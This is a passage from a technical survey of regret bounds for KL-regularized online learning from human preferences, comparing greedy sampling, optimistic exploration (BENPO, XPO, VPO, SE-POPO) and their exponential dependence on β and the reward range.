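The sum of the duality gaps over T rounds is of order (d²/β) log²T. The same algorithm also satisfies a bound that doesn't depend on β, of order d√T up to logarithmic factors. Its oracles are a least-squares fit, an equilibrium solver and a best-response solver. Nayak and colleagues point out that the penalty also makes the equilibrium faster to compute. In games whose payoffs can be written out in full, known iterative methods approach the solution much faster with regularisation than without it.

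Nayak and colleagues extended the result to Markov games, in which the players each make H moves and each pair of moves affects the next situation. A player gains when its opponent is penalised for straying from the reference policy, so the value of a position can exceed any fixed limit. To handle this, they drew policies from equilibria, whose penalties are bounded, and used larger bonuses than optimism normally requires. The regret is of order (d³H⁷/β) log²T, where the factor H⁷ is ten million when H is ten.

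BENPO, a second algorithm by Nan and colleagues, removes the linearity assumption. It learns from votes, using the same kind of finite class 𝒫 of candidate preference models as Ye and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, the duality gaps add up to at most a constant times

d log(T|𝒫|/δ)/β,

where d is the eluder coefficient of the class. Nan and colleagues describe BENPO as the first method for general preferences to combine logarithmic regret with no factor of exp(1/β), under the standard KL penalty and without assuming linear win probabilities.

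BENPO resembles their algorithm, but its explorer searches over individual responses to each prompt, while their enhancer maximises an average over a whole policy. Nan and colleagues attribute the faster rate to this finer search. Large errors can cancel in an average, but the squared error on the most uncertain response bounds the average squared error of every policy, including the unknown π̃. This search requires maximising over all possible responses to each prompt, in addition to the minimax oracle and best-response computations.

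With an eluder coefficient of 10, a million candidate models, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, BENPO's bound after a million rounds is about 3,100 if the hidden constant is 1. The corresponding √T bound, √(dT log(T|𝒫|/δ)), is about 17,500. BENPO's bound becomes the lower of the two after roughly 30,000 rounds, or about three million if β = 0.01.

Nan and colleagues used a β of at most 0.0025 in their language-model experiments with a simpler method. At β = 0.0025, 1/β² is 160,000, so even a problem with an eluder coefficient of 1 would need more than 160,000 rounds before the logarithmic bound became better. Their runs used 60,000 prompts in total. This comparison relies on worst-case bounds with unknown constants, but it suggests that the logarithmic rate may have little to do with how such models learn in practice.

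*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) replaces the exact equilibrium with repeated policy updates and keeps the fast rate, with an error of order 1/n after n samples. But its method learns from a fixed dataset, so it doesn't need to explore. Nan and colleagues leave open whether an online learner can achieve logarithmic regret using only oracles that optimise a single objective.

### When no candidate model is correct

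All of these results assume that the class of candidates contains the true reward or preference model. That is unlikely for human judgements of text. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, studied what happens when the assumption fails. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best candidate reward function. They add ζ to the bonus in KL-UCB, so that the inflated reward still stays above the true one, and prove a regret bound of order

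(1/β) [d log(NT/δ) + Tζ²].

The new term grows in proportion to T because more data can't remove an error that every candidate shares. By the second-order argument, a permanent error of ζ adds about ζ²/β to the regret bound per round. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.05 adds 0.025 per round and an error of 0.01 adds 0.001. A stronger penalty reduces this amount because the policy depends less on the estimated reward.

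The linear term from the permanent error eventually dominates the bound. If d is 10, log(NT/δ) is about 25 and ζ is 0.05, it overtakes the logarithmic term after about 100,000 rounds, whatever the value of β. From then on, exploring with the same class has little effect on the bound, and the learner needs a richer class of reward models. A richer class usually has a larger eluder dimension, so it takes longer to learn.

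The algorithm also needs the value of ζ, which nobody can measure directly. Hong and colleagues suggest running copies of the algorithm with different guesses and using a standard method to select among them. Their guarantee covers observed rewards with well-behaved noise. They leave preference votes to future work, along with reward errors that are usually small but occasionally enormous. Other researchers have found that a KL penalty may offer little protection against such errors.

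## The case that greedy sampling is enough

KL-UCB, OMG and BENPO all achieve logarithmic regret by seeking out uncertain responses or payoffs, which takes extra computation in every round. Wu and colleagues proved that log T regret is achievable without this search. Their learner acts directly on its best estimate, and the randomness that the KL penalty preserves provides the exploration.

### Every optimal policy stays near the reference

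Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The closed form from the first section then writes any optimal policy as

π_f(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(f(x,y)/β) / Z_f(x),

where f is the reward. The equilibrium of a preference game has the same form, with f(x,y) equal to the response's win rate against the equilibrium policy, which is also between 0 and 1. So whatever the judge prefers, the best policy belongs to this one family. Wu and colleagues build everything on a simple property of the family. For every policy in it and every response,

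exp(−1/β) ≤ π_f(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(1/β).

This follows from writing the ratio as exp(f/β)/Z_f. The numerator lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and so does Z_f, because it is the average of exp(f/β) over responses from the reference policy. The ratio therefore lies between exp(-1/β) and exp(1/β), so any two policies in the family differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β) on any response.

With β = 1, a response that the optimal policy gives half the time must have a probability of at least 18% under the reference policy. The learner doesn't need to know in advance which response this is, because sampling from the reference policy produces it at a steady rate. The number of comparisons that include it therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, t, and the squared error of the estimate falls as 1/t. The loss in each round falls at the same rate, so total regret grows logarithmically.

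This argument depends on the KL penalty. Without it, the ratio between two candidate policies can be infinite, and a greedy learner can abandon a good response after a few unlucky votes and never try it again. With the penalty, the greedy policy can't push any response's probability below exp(−1/β) times its reference probability, however bad the early votes were.

### The algorithm

The learner starts with the reference policy. Each round then has four steps:

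1. A prompt arrives. The learner samples one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. The judge votes.
3. The learner picks the candidate model that gives all the votes so far the highest likelihood. This is a reward function under the Bradley-Terry model and a table of win probabilities for general preferences.
4. The next policy is the exact optimum for the fitted reward, or the equilibrium of the fitted game.

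Steps 3 and 4 are the same as for the main agent of Ye and colleagues, but the second response comes from the reference policy instead of an enhancer. As in XPO, comparing with a reference response helps the learner recover from an unlucky vote.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, steps 3 and 4 together amount to minimising the DPO loss over the policies that are optimal for some candidate reward. Greedy sampling is then XPO with α = 0, so the two algorithms differ by a single term in the loss.

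### The theorems and their exponential factor

Wu and colleagues state the same bound for both kinds of preferences. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most of order

exp(1/β) d log(NT/δ),

where N is the number of candidate models and d is their eluder coefficient. For general preferences, regret adds up the strongest opponent's advantage in each round.

For Bradley-Terry preferences, the exponential factor enters at the second step of the proof:

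1. Votes depend only on differences in reward, so the proof measures the estimate's error on pairs. The shortfall in a round is at most 1/β times the mean squared error on pairs whose first response comes from an unknown policy π̃ and whose second comes from the reference policy. Here π̃ is optimal for some reward between the estimate and the truth.
2. The learner's own pairs have a first response from its current policy, not from π̃. Both policies belong to the family, so switching from one to the other multiplies the bound by at most exp(2/β).
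3. On the learner's own pairs, the squared errors add up to at most about d log(NT/δ).

The full factor is therefore exp(2/β)/β, which is larger than the exp(1/β) in the theorem. KL-UCB avoids the second step because its bonus makes the average squared error largest at the learner's own policy.

This proof gives a much larger bound for general preferences than for Bradley-Terry preferences. The strongest opponent's best reply depends on the true win probabilities, so the proof also has to bound how much that reply changes when the true probabilities replace the fitted ones. Bounding this change involves dividing by normalising sums that can be as small as exp(−1/β) and switching between policies several more times. The resulting factor is of order exp(3/β)/β + exp(9/β)/β³. With β = 1, the constants multiplying d log(NT/δ) are about 80 for Bradley-Terry preferences and 130,000 for general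 ones.

Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential dependence is necessary, but at least some of it is for their algorithm. In the two-response example where online DPO stalled, greedy sampling starts from the same reference policy and draws the same pairs of dull responses. If ties are broken unfavourably, it can stall for the same ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds. Any logarithmic bound for this algorithm must therefore contain a factor exponential in 1/β, although the exponent could be far smaller than those in the proofs.

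They also proved a version for fixed datasets, in which the learner fits a model once and solves for its policy once. If every response in the dataset comes from the reference policy, Bradley-Terry preferences require at most

6 exp(2/β + 1) log(N/δ)/(βε)

votes for an error of ε. With β = 1, a million candidate rewards and δ = 0.05, that is about 20,000 votes for an error of 0.1 and 200,000 for an error of 0.01. The bounded ratio takes the place of the coverage assumption that Zhao and colleagues made in 2024. This theorem is slightly awkward for the name "greedy sampling", because the learner gets its guarantee without drawing a single comparison from the greedy policy. The number of votes also doesn't depend on the eluder coefficient, which suggests that the online bound might not need it either.

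### Removing the eluder coefficient

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues proved that greedy sampling is enough. They begin with a learner that observes rewards and samples from the optimal policy for its least-squares estimate of the reward function.

Earlier proofs bound the surprise in each new response separately. The new proof uses all the past rounds together:

- After t − 1 rounds, take the current estimate's mean squared error under each policy used so far, and add these errors up. With high probability, the total is at most C = 72 log(2NT³/δ), however many rounds have passed.
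- The unknown policy π̃ belongs to the same family as every one of those past policies. The error under π̃ is therefore at most exp(2/β) times the error under any of them.
- It follows that the error under π̃ is at most exp(2/β) times their average, which is C/(t − 1).

Adding this up over rounds gives regret of order

(1/β) exp(2/β) log T log(NT/δ).

A second factor of log T has replaced d.

A proof can do without the eluder coefficient, even though it can be enormous, because missing a hard-to-find response may add little regret when β is large. Suppose one response among 1,000 has reward 1, the others have reward 0, and the reference policy is uniform. As in the earlier example with one good response among n, the eluder dimension is about 1,000. With β = 1, however, the optimal policy gives the good response only 0.27% of the time, and a learner that never finds it loses about 0.0007 per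 round. With β = 0.1, the learner loses 0.31 per round, and exp(2/β) grows from 7 to almost 500 million.

For preference feedback, Wang and colleagues analyse the algorithm described above unchanged. The eluder coefficient also disappears from the bound here, but the exponential factor remains, at exp(2/β)/β for Bradley-Terry preferences and exp(3/β)/β for general preferences.

They also found a much shorter route through the preference game. Let G be the strongest opponent's advantage in a round, and let E be the fitted model's mean squared error on the kind of pair the learner collects. As shown in the previous section, G equals β times the KL divergence between the learner's policy and the opponent's best reply, so a small G means that the two policies are close. The advantage also comes entirely from the fitted model's errors on responses where the two policies differ. If the policies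 are close, those errors can do little damage. Combining the two facts gives

G ≤ √(G · (2/β) exp(1/β) E),

and dividing by √G and squaring gives G ≤ (2/β) exp(1/β) E. The proof never has to track how the best reply moves, and only one exponential factor is left. With β = 1, the constant in front of d log(NT/δ) falls from 130,000 to about 26.

The table compares the bounds, leaving out constants, the common factor of log(NT/δ) and smaller terms.

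| Result | General preferences | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, original theorem as stated | exp(1/β) d | exp(1/β) d |
| Greedy, factor in the original proof | (exp(3/β)/β + exp(9/β)/β³) d | (exp(2/β)/β) d |
| Greedy, shorter proof | (exp(1/β)/β) d | – |
| Greedy, without the eluder coefficient | (exp(3/β)/β) log T | (exp(2/β)/β) log T |
| Most uncertain second response | d/β | d/β |

The last row describes another algorithm by Wang and colleagues. It still draws the first response from the greedy policy, but then chooses the second response on which the candidate models disagree most, given the first. This requires a search over all responses again, but it removes the exponential factor. The algorithm also satisfies a bound of order √(dT), up to logarithms, which doesn't depend on β.

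For general preferences, the greedy bound without the eluder coefficient d is smaller than d/β only if exp(3/β) log T is smaller than d. Over a million rounds with β = 1, d has to exceed about 280, which is quite possible for a rich class of models. With β = 0.1, d would have to exceed 10¹⁴, which is impossible because each of the million rounds adds at most 1 to d. The proven advantage of greedy sampling is therefore limited to strong penalties. These are upper bounds, though, and the actual regret of either method may be much lower.

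### Exploring with a better second policy

The exponential factor arises because the learner relies on the reference policy to produce rare responses. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) removes this factor by drawing the second response from a more varied policy.

They describe each response by a list φ of d known features, and model its chance of beating another response as

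P(y ≻ y′) = σ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′)).

The unknown matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the product. The two win probabilities therefore add to 1. Unlike a reward, this model can represent cyclic preferences. For example, if three responses are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1 and Θ has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), each response beats the next about 70% of the time.

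The learner plays the equilibrium of its fitted game, as before. Its second response comes from an exploration policy whose responses vary in every direction of feature space. A number C_min measures how well that policy covers the least-covered direction, and it can't exceed 1/d because feature vectors have length at most 1. Lee and colleagues proved that regret is at most of the order of the smaller of

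d⁴ log²T/(β C_min) and d² √T log T/√C_min,

leaving out a factor for the slope of the sigmoid. Neither expression is exponential in 1/β. The second remains finite as β approaches 0, whereas the bound that Wu and colleagues proved becomes infinite.

The result also covers penalties other than KL, provided they are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic function. The proof, like the shorter one above, bounds the opponent's advantage by an expression that contains the same advantage under a square root. The squared error and the resulting logarithmic rate therefore don't depend on the formula for KL divergence.

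This supports the third view less than it first appears to, because although the first response is greedy, the exploration now comes from a policy that somebody has to supply. Lee and colleagues argue that developers could get enough variety by sampling from several models or at several temperatures. They also show that a learner can find an approximate exploration policy with an amount of work that doesn't grow with T, provided the prompts cover the feature space. Both approaches seem reasonable for a modest number of known features, but a language model has many useful features, and they aren't known in advance.

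The dependence on d is also steep. With ten features, the best possible C_min and all hidden constants equal to 1, the √T bound is about 3.6 million after a million rounds. Regret in this game can't exceed 1 per round, so the bound is uninformative until roughly 20 million rounds.

### Greedy and optimistic learners in simulation

Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimism on small synthetic problems. Each problem had six fixed actions, each a random list of five numbers, and every round used a new random prompt of the same kind. Random weights determined the rewards or the win probabilities. They set β = 1 and ran each experiment five times.

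For Bradley-Terry preferences, the optimistic learners added either a smaller or a larger uncertainty bonus to the estimated reward. Regret grew at nearly the same rate for all the learners, but greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the worse constant in their bound.

The results for general preferences looked similar. However, the enhancer was too difficult to compute, so the experiments used the winner of a small tournament among several responses sampled from the greedy policy as the second response. This weakens the comparison because a tournament favours responses that tend to win, while the enhancer selects responses that the learner is uncertain about.

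With β = 1, no candidate policy can make an action more than 2.7 times as likely as the reference policy does, so these problems hardly test exploration. Further runs with β at ½ and ⅓ also converged. Wang and colleagues tried a far wider range, from β = 2 down to β = 0.0005, on a problem with three prompts, three actions and five candidate reward functions. They ran greedy sampling and KL-UCB for 5,000 rounds and averaged over ten runs. Greedy sampling had much lower regret under strong and moderate penalties, so KL-UCB's bonus was harmful there. Under weak penalties, greedy sampling could settle on a bad action, and KL-UCB did better.

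That reversal matches the theory and is better evidence than a comparison of upper bounds. But the learners in this experiment observed rewards rather than votes. Neither paper tested greedy sampling with learning from votes under a weak penalty, which is the most worrying case in theory.

### What greedy sampling still has to compute

Greedy sampling needs no confidence set, bonus or search for an enhancer. For general preferences, however, the learner still has to fit a preference model and solve for its equilibrium in every round. The method of Ye and colleagues also requires these two steps, so greedy sampling saves only the work of choosing the second response. Lee and colleagues assume access to computational oracles, including an exact equilibrium solver.

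The objection is much weaker under the Bradley-Terry model, because the learner can minimise the DPO loss, which developers already do, and no game is involved.

Wu and colleagues found the equilibrium in their simulations by repeated substitution. They computed every action's win rate against the current policy, put those win rates into the equilibrium formula to get a new policy, and repeated. This converged in their experiments, but it can fail when β is small. An example is the earlier A-B-C cycle, in which each response beats the next with two thirds of the votes, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.01. If the current policy nearly always answers A, the formula gives a new policy that nearly always answers C, because C beats A. The next policy answers B, the one after that answers A, and so on indefinitely. For this cycle, the method converges only when β is above about 0.1. Smaller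 steps, as in mirror descent, avoid the problem but take more iterations.

The learner could also solve the game less often. Lee and colleagues analyse a method that draws both responses from the exploration policy for a while, then solves the game once and keeps the resulting policy. Ignoring factors that depend on the features, its regret is at most of order √(T/β) or T^(2/3), depending on how long it explores. The second bound does not depend on β. Both grow much faster than log T.

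The averaging argument of Wang and colleagues allows a better compromise, which they don't mention, where the learner solves a new game only when its number of votes has doubled. The estimate in use is then always based on at least about half of the available votes, so the bound on each round's loss at most roughly doubles and regret still grows logarithmically. A million rounds would need about 20 equilibrium computations instead of a million, but each would still have to cover every response the model could write.

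## How large the exponential factors are

Greedy sampling can stall for exponentially many rounds in the two-response example where online DPO stalls. This is consistent with its regret bound, which grows only as log T in the number of rounds but has a large constant. If we keep only the factors that involve β and T, the bound that Wu and colleagues state is exp(1/β) log T. At β = 0.01, a passive learner in the example can incur regret of about 17,000 over its first 130,000 rounds, while the greedy bound after the same number of rounds is about 3 × 10⁴⁴. The exponential factor covers the regret that the learner may incur before it has enough data for regret to grow logarithmically.

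A better proof could not make the greedy bound much smaller, because the worst case needs a factor close to exp(1/β). The wait in that example grows only as exp(1/(8β)), but a variation on it has a much longer wait. In the variation, the good response has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of exp(−0.9/β), and the dull one has a reward of 0. At β = 0.05, that probability is about one in 66 million. A learner that keeps sampling from the reference policy has a 37% chance of not seeing the good response in 33 million rounds, and it loses about 0.11 in each of them. The wait in the original example is six rounds at the same β. Replacing 0.9 with a number closer to 1 lengthens the wait but reduces the loss per round. Greedy sampling can get stuck in this way if it breaks ties unfavourably.

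In the preference game, a response's advantage over the reference policy is at most ½, so the same construction only gives waits of up to about exp(1/(2β)).

### When the logarithmic bound becomes smaller

Methods that explore deliberately can have √T bounds with no factor of exp(1/β). If every other constant is 1, the greedy bound is smaller than √T only when T exceeds exp(2/β) log²T. Halving β therefore roughly squares the number of rounds this takes.

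The table also shows when the greedy bound falls below T. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a learner can lose at most 1 per round, so a regret bound above T is uninformative. The last column replaces exp(1/β) with 1/β, as in the bound for BENPO, which searches for the most uncertain response.

| β | exp(1/β) | Rounds until the greedy bound is below T | Rounds until the greedy bound is below √T | Rounds until (1/β) log T is below √T |
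|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | at once | 2 × 10² | at once |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1,000 | 5 × 10⁶ | 1,300 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 280,000 | 3 × 10¹¹ | 8,100 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 3 × 10⁴⁵ | 3 × 10⁹¹ | 2 million |
| 0.0025 | 5 × 10¹⁷³ | 2 × 10¹⁷⁶ | 2 × 10³⁵³ | 50 million |

Greedy sampling has the better guarantee after a couple of hundred rounds at β = 1, but only after 300 billion rounds at β = 0.1. These figures use the factor stated in the theorem, but the original proof gives exp(2/β)/β for Bradley-Terry preferences. With that factor, the crossover at β = 0.1 is at about 6 × 10²² rounds.

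### The values of β in real training

Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct using values of β between 0.000625 and 0.0025. So exp(1/β) was at least e⁴⁰⁰ in every run, which made the greedy bound far too large to give a useful guarantee for 60,000 prompts.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human comparisons, worked best with a larger β, around 0.01 to 0.02. If rewards lie between 0 and R, an optimal policy can multiply a response's reference probability by up to exp(R/β), so values of β are hard to compare without knowing R. The runs by Nan and colleagues are easier to interpret because their payoff is a win probability, which can't exceed 1.

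INPO, the passive method in those runs, did not stall. It improved on the base model on all four chat benchmarks with β = 0.0025 and on three of them with β = 0.00125, but it did worse than the base model on all four with β = 0.000625. This decline differs from the stalling that the lower bound describes, in which the learner stays at the base model. Nan and colleagues attribute the decline to the step size, which was eight times the default in that run. Since β also fell, the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

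The lower bound applies at β = 0.0025 only if the base model gives its better answers with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If better answers were that rare on most prompts, INPO could not have improved the model at all. The exponential factor describes the worst reference policy that a theorem allows for a given β, and developers start from much better ones. But INPO's gains are averages over many prompts. A model can improve on most prompts and still never produce the best answer to a few hard ones, with little effect on its benchmark scores.

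### How far trained models move from their starting point

The proofs for greedy sampling use exp(1/β) as a limit on the ratio between two policies' probabilities for the same response. If the real ratios were much smaller, the same argument would give a much better bound.

Ye and colleagues cite an average ratio of more than exp(25) from an Anthropic training run, which suggests that the exponential factors are much smaller than e⁴⁰⁰. But even with exp(25) in place of exp(1/β), the greedy bound is above T for the first two trillion rounds. If the trained policy was optimal for some reward, the measurement also implies that R/β was at least 25, whereas the greedy guarantee is most useful when R/β is around 1.

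Their other figure is a KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma chat models. Neither model was the starting point for training the other, so this figure does not measure how far preference training moves a model.

Ratios like these also overstate how much a learner has to discover, because they multiply over tokens. In a response of 500 tokens, a ratio of exp(25) means each token is on average only about 5% more likely than before. Much of this increase could come from small changes in wording and tone that improve the answer only slightly. The proofs compare policies on complete responses, so they don't distinguish unfamiliar phrasing from unfamiliar ideas.

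### The second exponential factor comes from the reward range

The greedy bound assumes rewards between 0 and 1. With a wider range, Bradley-Terry bounds also contain factors such as the e^(2R) in XPO's error bound. The number of votes XPO needs for a given accuracy contains the square of that factor, e^(4R).

The last column of this table gives the approximate number of votes needed to tell whether a response leads its opponent by R or by R + 1, with a 5% chance of error either way.

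| R | e^(2R) | e^(4R) | Chance that the weaker response wins | Votes to tell a lead of R from R + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 55 | 27% | 70 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 0.67% | 2,600 |
| 10 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0045% | 390,000 |

A near-certain vote carries little information because its result would almost always be the same under either hypothesis. If a response leads by 5, it wins 99.3% of its votes, and if it leads by 6, it wins 99.8%. Only the rare upsets help to tell the two apart. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, express this as an approximation:

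error in the reward difference ≈ error in the win probability / slope of the sigmoid.

At a lead of 5, the slope is about 0.0066, so an error of one percentage point in the win probability corresponds to an error of about 1.5 in the reward.

The number of votes in the last column grows roughly as e^R, much more slowly than e^(4R). The theorem for XPO therefore probably overstates how many votes are needed, but that number does grow exponentially if the learner keeps comparing good responses with a bad one.

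Chen and colleagues argue that large reward ranges are common, for example when a question has only one correct answer. If a judge picks the correct answer 999 times in 1,000, the implied reward gap is about 6.9. With R equal to that gap, e^(2R) is about a million.

The developer can't change this gap but can choose which responses to compare. Suppose a learner must determine whether a new response is as good as a familiar one or better by 1. It needs about 2,600 votes if it compares the new response with a dull one that the familiar response beats by 5, but only about 45 if it compares the new response directly with the familiar one.

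### Replacing the opponent as the learner improves

SE-POPO, the algorithm that Chen and colleagues propose, makes use of this by replacing the opponent in stages. It works as follows:

1. The reference policy is the first opponent.
2. In each round of a stage, the learner samples one response from its current policy and one from the opponent, and asks the judge to vote. It then minimises the DPO loss with a bonus for policies that expect a high win rate against the opponent.
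3. At the end of the stage, the opponent becomes an equal mixture of the policies from that stage. The learner then starts again from the reference policy.
4. After about R stages, the learner returns the last mixture.

Votes against a much weaker opponent can show that a response is better, but not how good it is. If a response wins at least 73% of its votes, its reward is at least 1 higher than the opponent's. Each stage can therefore raise the opponent's reward by about 1 wherever the opponent is still far from the best response. After R stages, the opponent is usually close enough to the best response for votes to show how good a response is.

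A lemma makes the last step precise. Let y* be the best response to a prompt, y the learner's response and y′ the opponent's. If y leads y′ by at most 1, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20R [P(y* ≻ y′) − P(y ≻ y′)].

Here a small shortfall in win rate implies a small shortfall in reward. Converting one to the other introduces a factor of 20R, whereas earlier proofs had an exponential factor.

SE-POPO comes within ε of the best policy after about dR⁷/ε² votes, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the number of candidate rewards. Xie and colleagues had left open whether any efficient algorithm could avoid an exponential dependence on the reward range, and this bound shows that one can. For R = 10, R⁷ is ten million, compared with 2.4 × 10¹⁷ for e^(4R). But e^R, which is closer to the growth in the earlier table, is only about 22,000. The bound therefore doesn't show that SE-POPO needs fewer votes in practice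 when R is moderate.

The guarantee applies to plain reward, with no KL penalty, and requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds in a stage. With 10,000 rounds per stage, β would have to be well below 0.01, which is not far from values used in practice. The theorem also requires the best policy to have a bounded KL divergence from the reference. This condition is mild because the divergence grows only logarithmically as the best response becomes rarer. If the reference policy gives the best response once in 70 billion attempts, the divergence is 25.

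Two other assumptions are harder to accept. The main theorem assumes that win probabilities are weighted sums of d known features, which fits poorly with the nonlinear sigmoid of the Bradley-Terry model, although an appendix extends the result to other classes. The learner must also find the exact minimum of its loss. Computing the bonus requires new samples from the model throughout training. Chen and colleagues found this extremely slow, so in practice they drop the part of the bonus that needs the samples. The remaining part lowers the likelihood of the opponent's responses, much as XPO's term lowers the likelihood of reference responses. Chen and colleagues proved that dropping the other part matters little when β is small.

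Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of opponent separately, using iterative DPO with no bonus. After three iterations, the model beat its starting point about 91% of the time if both responses in each pair had come from the current policy, and 89% if one had come from the reference policy. The average reward differed more. From the second iteration to the third it rose from −3.35 to −0.02 with two current responses, but only from −4.09 to −2.63 with a reference response. (Their table prints the two final rewards the other way round, but this order agrees with their text and their main results.)

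The experiment supports the idea that votes against a weak opponent become less useful, but it doesn't show an exponential effect. A win rate of 90% corresponds to a reward gap of about 2.2, where the slope of the sigmoid is still more than a third of its maximum.

### When optimism causes the delay

Drawing both responses from the current policy avoids weak opponents, but it can fail for another reason. Li and Yan proved this for VPO, an optimistic method closely related to XPO, in an example with one prompt and three responses. One response has reward 1 and the other two have reward 0. The reference policy gives all three equally often, so no response is rare at the start.

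VPO measures its optimism against a fixed calibration policy, which here gives the good response more than half the time. With probability 4/9, the first pair contains only bad responses. The vote then provides no information about the good response, so the bonus determines the reward the learner assigns to it. The bonus is largest when the learner can beat the calibration policy by as much as possible, so the learner gives the good response the lowest possible reward, 0, and at least one bad response the highest, R. Its next policy then produces the good response with probability at most 1/(2 + exp(R/β)), and the next pair almost certainly contains two bad responses again.

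If R/β is at least 3, VPO has at least a 16% chance of losing at least ½ in every round from the second up to round ½ exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. This holds for any positive bonus weight, so tuning the weight can't prevent these losses. The exponential factor in VPO's own regret bound therefore at least partly reflects how the algorithm behaves.

XPO draws its second response from the reference policy, which would soon reveal the good response in the example above. Li and Yan's other lower bound covers that approach. It uses a dull response with reward 0 and two good ones with rewards R and R − 2. The reference policy gives each good response with probability only 1/M, so the opponent's response is nearly always the dull one. Both good responses beat it almost every time, so the learner rates them equally and gives each about half the time, although a direct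 comparison would favour the better one 88% of the time.

With probability at least 1/64, this learner stays at least 0.01 below the optimum until round M or round ½e^R, whichever comes first. For R = 10, that can again be about 11,000 rounds. The 0.01 figure is conservative, and for small β the loss is close to 1 per round when M is well below exp(R/β). But the result requires a reference policy that rarely gives either good response. If it gave each 1% of the time, M would be 100 and the guaranteed delay would be only 100 rounds.

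SE-POPO replaces the opponent in stages, but Li and Yan's own algorithm replaces it in every round, drawing one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy. It then fits the reward with a bonus for how much the learner could improve on the current policy. In the last example, the learner would soon compare the two good responses directly.

They proved that its regret is at most of order

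τ + M^β T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

multiplied by a polynomial in R, log T and the number of responses A. Here β is the KL weight. Whenever one response's exponentiated reward is at least τ times another's, the reference policy must give the better response at least 1/M times as often as the worse one. A poor reference policy has little effect when β is small, because M appears only as M^β. In the two-response example where online DPO stalled, M is about 270,000 at β = 0.01, but M^β is only 1.13. An exponential could still return if M were as large as exp(R/β), since M^β would then be e^R.

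The drawback is a worse dependence on T. With all other factors set to 1, the bound after a million rounds is about 1,400 for β = 0.1, compared with about 300,000 for exp(1/β) log T. For β = 1, it is the larger of the two, at 10,000 compared with 38.

Li and Yan conjecture that any method that avoids exponential factors must have regret that grows faster than √T. Later work makes this doubtful, at least for factors in 1/β. BENPO, the algorithm by Nan and colleagues that picks the most uncertain second response, has logarithmic regret and no factor of exp(1/β), although its guarantee is for the preference game and not for rewards. Li and Yan's rate also gets worse as β grows, which is odd because a stronger penalty reduces the regret from errors in the other analyses. The conjecture may still hold for exponential factors in R.

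The theorem covers a single prompt and assumes that the reward of one response gives no information about any other. The bound also contains a term of order A²√T, so with 100 responses it is uninformative for at least the first 100 million rounds. A language model can write far more than 100 responses to any prompt, and the analysis provides no way to generalise between them.

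## What the oracles cost on a language model

A method that needs fewer votes but more computation is of little use if that computation is too large to run. The table lists the computational oracles each method assumes. The last two columns omit extra logarithmic factors and anything that doesn't depend on T or β.

| Method | Assumed subroutines | Regret growth | Dependence on 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
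| Xiong and colleagues | Fit a reward; sample from its exact optimum; find the most uncertain policy | √T | None |
| Ye and colleagues | Fit a preference model; solve the game; find the most uncertain policy | √T | None |
| XPO | Find the global minimum of a non-convex loss | √T | None, apart from V_max |
| Greedy sampling, Bradley-Terry | Minimise the DPO loss | log T | exp(1/β) |
| Greedy sampling, general preferences | Fit a preference model; solve the game | log T | exp(1/β) |
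| ENPO | Minimise a squared loss with an extra term; maximise a ratio over two policies | √T | 1/β² |
| BENPO | Fit a preference model; solve the game; find the most uncertain response to each prompt | log T | 1/β |

For ENPO, their exploration method for general preferences, Nan and colleagues proved a bound on regret against one fixed competitor. The 1/β² factor in that bound is the product of two constants, each of order 1/β. If β = 0.0025 and everything else is set to 1, the bound exceeds T for the first 26 billion rounds, so a bound can be uninformative even without an exponential factor.

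### Fitting the votes

The maximum likelihood fit is the mildest assumption, because developers already train reward models this way. In experiments, Ye and colleagues retrained a preference model in each of three rounds on all the votes collected so far. Their preference model is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and outputs the letter of the better one. Nothing guarantees that its win probabilities for the two orders of the responses add up to 1, so they shuffled the order during training to discourage it from favouring one position.

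Refitting on all the votes collected so far multiplies the work, but the increase is manageable when batches are large. In the earlier example with 20 rounds of 738,000 votes, the learner would process about 140 million votes to learn from 15 million. With one vote per round for a million rounds, it would process 500 billion.

Checking whether the fit is good enough is harder. The proof by Wu and colleagues requires the fitted model to make the votes at least as likely as the true model does. The squared errors on past pairs then sum to at most log(N/δ), which is about 17 for a million candidates and δ = 0.05. Any shortfall in log-likelihood adds a comparable amount to this limit. A shortfall of 0.0001 per vote comes to 100 over a million votes, so a training run that looks finished could still leave several times the error that the theorem allows. Nobody can measure the shortfall, because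 the true model is unknown. A large network could offset the shortfall by memorising noisy votes, but a class that flexible has a far larger log N.

### Computing the best policy

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best policy for a fitted reward has a closed form, but sampling from it takes a lot of compute. One exact method is rejection sampling, which draws responses from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability that falls exponentially as its reward drops below the maximum. Xiong and colleagues calculate that if the reward gap between an average sample and the best one is 1, and β = 0.1, the learner accepts about one response in 22,000.

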